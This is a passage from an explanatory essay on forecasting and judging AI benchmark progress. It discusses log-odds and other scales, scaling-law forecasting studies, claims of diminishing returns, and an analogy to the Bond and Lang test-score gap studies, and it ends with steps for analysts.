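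The choice of ceiling also affects this prediction. With the 95% ceiling that Marcus suggested months before o1 came out, the log-odds line predicts 92.5% for o1, only 0.2 points too high.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each forecasting method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the record scores in the next one. Some methods predicted scores directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score.

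| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error from release date, points | Typical error from training computation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo ratings from users' votes | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through a composite of benchmark scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The direct route fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a straight line to their log-odds. To predict scores from computation, Pimpale and colleagues followed Owen, who did so directly in 2024. They cite Owen's finding that performance rises roughly in line with the logarithm of computation. They also use Owen's correction, which replaces each model's actual computation with the smallest amount that would have achieved the same loss.

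All six methods end with the same logistic curve, so the test cannot show whether log-odds are better than log error. The composite's advantage more likely comes from pooling several benchmarks, which averages out some of their noise. The results are also noisy, because few models set records.

Pimpale and colleagues then predicted Elo from date, and scores from Elo, to forecast that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. They warned that this might be too low, because it left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The record in early 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast was too high by 6 points, or 0.46 in log-odds. They had assumed a ceiling of 100%, and OpenAI later found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems in its audit.

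### What rescaling cannot recover

Predictions for individual tasks have been much less successful. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, examined whether tasks that improved quickly from one model to a larger one kept doing so as models grew further. For DeepMind's Gopher models, it compared each task's gain up to the 7-billion-parameter version with its gain from there to 280 billion. The correlation was about zero. Results were similar for two other model families, Chinchilla and PaLM.

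Several readers attributed the lack of correlation to the use of percentages. The author converted the Gopher scores to logits and again found no correlation. For MMLU, the result was the same when the author removed part of the score expected from guessing before the conversion.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, objected that scores on individual tasks contain too much sampling error for such a comparison. The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative. A middle score that is too high by chance raises the first gain and lowers the second by the same amount, so pure noise would produce a correlation of −0.5.

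Real differences between tasks push the correlation back up. If each task's true gain is the same in both steps, the two effects cancel when true gains vary as much across tasks as the noise in a single score. For tasks with 100 questions and scores near 50%, that is a spread of about 5 points. Such a spread is plausible for one set of tasks, but the author thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel every time.

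Alternatively, performance on each task may follow an S-shaped curve that starts to rise at an unpredictable model size. If most of the rise happens within the 40-fold jump from 7 to 280 billion parameters, earlier gains will be of little use for predicting later ones, whichever scale is used. The post therefore gives no reason to prefer logits to percentages or the reverse. It also doesn't rule out predicting averages over many tasks, which can rise smoothly even when individual tasks do not.

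*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) finds a more specific cause in how multiple-choice tests turn a model's probabilities into a score. The study used five model families and twelve benchmarks to measure how closely the result for each question tracked training computation at each step of this calculation.

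The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this logarithm had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. Converting it back to a probability doesn't change a rank correlation, because the values stay in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options lowers the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and then marking each answer as right or wrong lowers it further.

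Predictability is lost because accuracy also depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It gets the question right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has all the remaining 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same order of measures, from most to least predictable, in at least 82.4% of their comparisons.

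Converting a model's final accuracy to another scale can't recover the probabilities it gave the correct answers, because two models with the same accuracy may have given those answers very different probabilities. An analyst who wants better forecasts has to record the probabilities.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced accuracy with bits-per-byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts on 73.3% of the benchmarks. However, people usually want to know the accuracy, so the bits-per-byte forecasts have to be converted back to it.

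*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found that this conversion turned small errors in predicted bits-per-byte into poor forecasts of accuracy, even when stronger models were available to fit the second curve well. For example, if a change of 0.1 bits-per-byte corresponds to two units of log-odds, an error of 0.02 bits-per-byte moves the forecast by about 10 percentage points near 50%, but by only about 2 points near 95%.

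Predicting accuracy directly can work when the extrapolation is short. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a power law to accuracy and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error below 3 points. The fit left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, so it is little help in predicting when an ability will first appear.

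### Diminishing returns compared with what

A forecast can also be the baseline for deciding whether progress has slowed. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern defines diminishing returns as results worse than the known scaling laws predict. Someone who calls every shrinking yearly gain a slowdown is instead using a constant yearly gain as the baseline.

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* used the report to support a general argument that language models should gain less and less from more data, just as someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much after reading a hundred.

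Gwern answered in the comments that returns to data had always diminished and that developers had measured the rate and planned for it. OpenAI, for example, had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs. Gwern thought the reports about Orion mattered because they hinted that it had performed below the predicted curve.

Suppose that errors halve whenever training computation grows a hundredfold. If a model gets 20% of answers wrong, the next two models, each trained with 100 times as much computation as the last, get 10% and 5% wrong. The third model would disappoint anyone who expected another 10-point gain, but its error rate is exactly what the law predicts. If it used only ten times as much computation as the second, the law would predict 7.1% wrong. Gwern made a similar point about GPT-4's successor, whose gains would be modest if OpenAI had increased computation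 by 10 times instead of 100.

Gwern's baseline has the advantage that its verdict does not depend on the scale, because a score below the prediction stays below it on any scale that preserves the order of scores. Any disagreement is then about whether the prediction was right.

The prediction can be wrong if it ignores irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training can remove. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that ignoring it can make improvement with scale look less than half as steep as it is. Suppose the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 to 2.25 across three models, and 2.0 of it is irreducible. The reducible part halves each time, as the law predicts. An analyst who expected the total loss to keep falling by the same proportion would predict 2.08 for the third model and wrongly conclude from the actual 2.25 that returns had diminished.

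Outsiders often cannot compare progress with the computation used. Pimpale and colleagues left computation out of their final forecasts because developers no longer disclose it for most leading models. Marcus also lacked this figure for GPT-4 Turbo, so he could only compare its score with the earlier pace of improvement over time.

There is also a good argument against treating the laws as the only baseline. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that charts of the laws use logarithmic axes, which hide diminishing returns. In the example above, the second halving of errors takes 100 times as much computation as the first. A developer checking whether a training run went as planned should compare it with the law, but an investor paying for the run has more reason to look at the cost.

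### How much of a verdict survives a change of scale

Economists have faced the same problem with school tests. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examines whether the gap in reading scores between black and white children in the United States widens in the early school years. In one survey, the gap grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade.

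Bond and Lang searched for the increasing scales that made this growth largest and smallest. They rebuilt the scale one score at a time, setting each new value to the previous one plus a squared number. A square cannot be negative, so no child could fall below another who had originally scored lower. They then recalculated the gap in each grade.

Depending on the scale, estimated growth in the gap ranged from −0.18 to +0.58 standard deviations, so the survey could not show whether the gap had widened or narrowed. In a second survey, for which the researchers used flexible smooth curves, the growth ranged from 0.05 to 0.64. After adjustment for a few family characteristics, black children entering school in the second survey did slightly better than white children on every scale compared, and this result barely changed between scales.

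The extreme scales had a few large jumps between scores and almost no difference between the rest. Bond and Lang did not rule them out for that reason. On the first survey's test, for instance, children had to pass a section on recognising words before they could attempt reading comprehension, so one step up may really have been worth more than the others.

They then narrowed the range by choosing the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. In the first survey, the growth of the gap changed from +0.36 to about −0.05, while the correlation between the early and later tests rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. In the second, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.62 and the gap still widened, but by 0.26 instead of 0.35. A scale that predicts only slightly better can therefore reverse the verdict, which is a reason not to choose an AI scale based on five forecasts.

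Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, instead used an outside standard, valuing each test score by how much education children with that score later completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the black-white gap was large and roughly constant across the grades.

Any three rising AI scores will show slowing on some increasing scales and acceleration on others, so searching all such scales can't rule out either verdict. A more useful calculation is how far the scale must be stretched to change the verdict. The break-even value is the earlier pace in percentage points divided by the later pace. It is how many times as much as an earlier point a later point must be worth, on average, for progress to have been steady.

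If scores are 70%, 85% and 94% in successive years, the gain falls from 15 points to 9. The break-even value is therefore 15/9, or about 1.7, meaning that progress is accelerating only if each later point is worth more than 1.7 times as much as an earlier one. On the log-odds scale the later points are worth 1.9 times as much, so progress accelerates. The table gives the same comparison for four real series.

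| Series | Break-even value | Log-odds | Log error | 1/error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME: o1, o4-mini, GPT-5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet top-1: 2012, 2015, 2019 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| MMLU: GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| MMLU: GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Progress accelerates on any scale whose value is above the break-even value. The slowdown on Mock AIME disappears on all three scales, while those on ImageNet and on MMLU up to o1 disappear only on the reciprocal scale. The flat year after GPT-4 would still be a slowdown on any reasonable scale. Even if GPT-4 Turbo's true gain were 0.8 points larger than measured, a difference of about two standard errors, the break-even value would still be 14.

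### Matching the scale to the use

Sometimes the purpose of the analysis settles the question. Suppose each right answer is worth v to a user and each wrong one costs c. With a share p of right answers, the average value of an attempt is

p·v − (1 − p)·c

If failures do no harm, value rises in proportion to the raw score. This might be true for a mathematician who can check proofs automatically and throw away the failed attempts. If a success is worth v = 1, success rates of 70%, 85% and 94% give values of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.94 per attempt, so the value grows by 0.15 in the first year and by only 0.09 in the second.

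If a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one earns, using the system loses money at any score below 90%. A customer who can choose not to use it gains nothing at 70% or 85%, but at 94% gains an average of 0.40 times the earnings from a right answer on each question. For this customer, the same three scores show a sharp acceleration.

Error counts are the natural measure when a user can tolerate only a limited number of failures. A company that can deal with 100 mistakes a day can process 1,000 cases a day if 10% go wrong, 2,000 if 5% do and 4,000 if 2.5% do, so its capacity is inversely proportional to the error rate. The reader who criticised the GPT-4 forecast made a similar point about air travel. With 100,000 flights a day, a safety rate of 99% would mean 1,000 crashes a day, while 99.99999% would mean one every hundred days, although the two rates are less than one percentage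 point apart.

Even when a failure matters little, the raw score is not always the better scale, because a user may be able to try again. If attempts are independent and successes are easy to recognise, success rates of 10%, 20% and 35% per attempt become 65%, 89% and 99% chances of at least one success in ten attempts. The gains then shrink from 24 points to 9, although they grow from 10 to 15 when measured per attempt.

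Calculations like these measure what progress was worth to a particular user, not how quickly the underlying ability grew. Two users can reach opposite verdicts from the same scores without either being wrong.

### Steps for an analyst

1. Choose the scale before looking at the newest scores, and write down what equal steps on it are supposed to mean. Choose the test, the models and the date that separates the two periods at the same time, since each of these can reverse a verdict too. If the reason for the scale is that it predicts well, also choose the measure of forecast error.

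2. State the ceiling and the guessing floor, along with the evidence for them, and repeat the calculation for other plausible values. On MMLU, the verdict on progress after GPT-4 changed within the range of ceilings that people had seriously proposed.

3. Show the result in percentage points, log-odds, log error and the reciprocal of the error rate, and give the break-even value. Readers can then judge for themselves whether later points were worth that much more. If the verdict changes between scales, report the disagreement as part of the finding.

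4. Give an interval for the change in pace as well as for each score. The ends of an interval for a score can be converted directly, so 92% to 97% becomes 2.44 to 3.48 in log-odds. The change in pace has to be recalculated on each scale, for example by resampling the test items. Intervals for forecasts should widen with distance from the data, because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, a small error in the fitted slope grows the further one extends the line.
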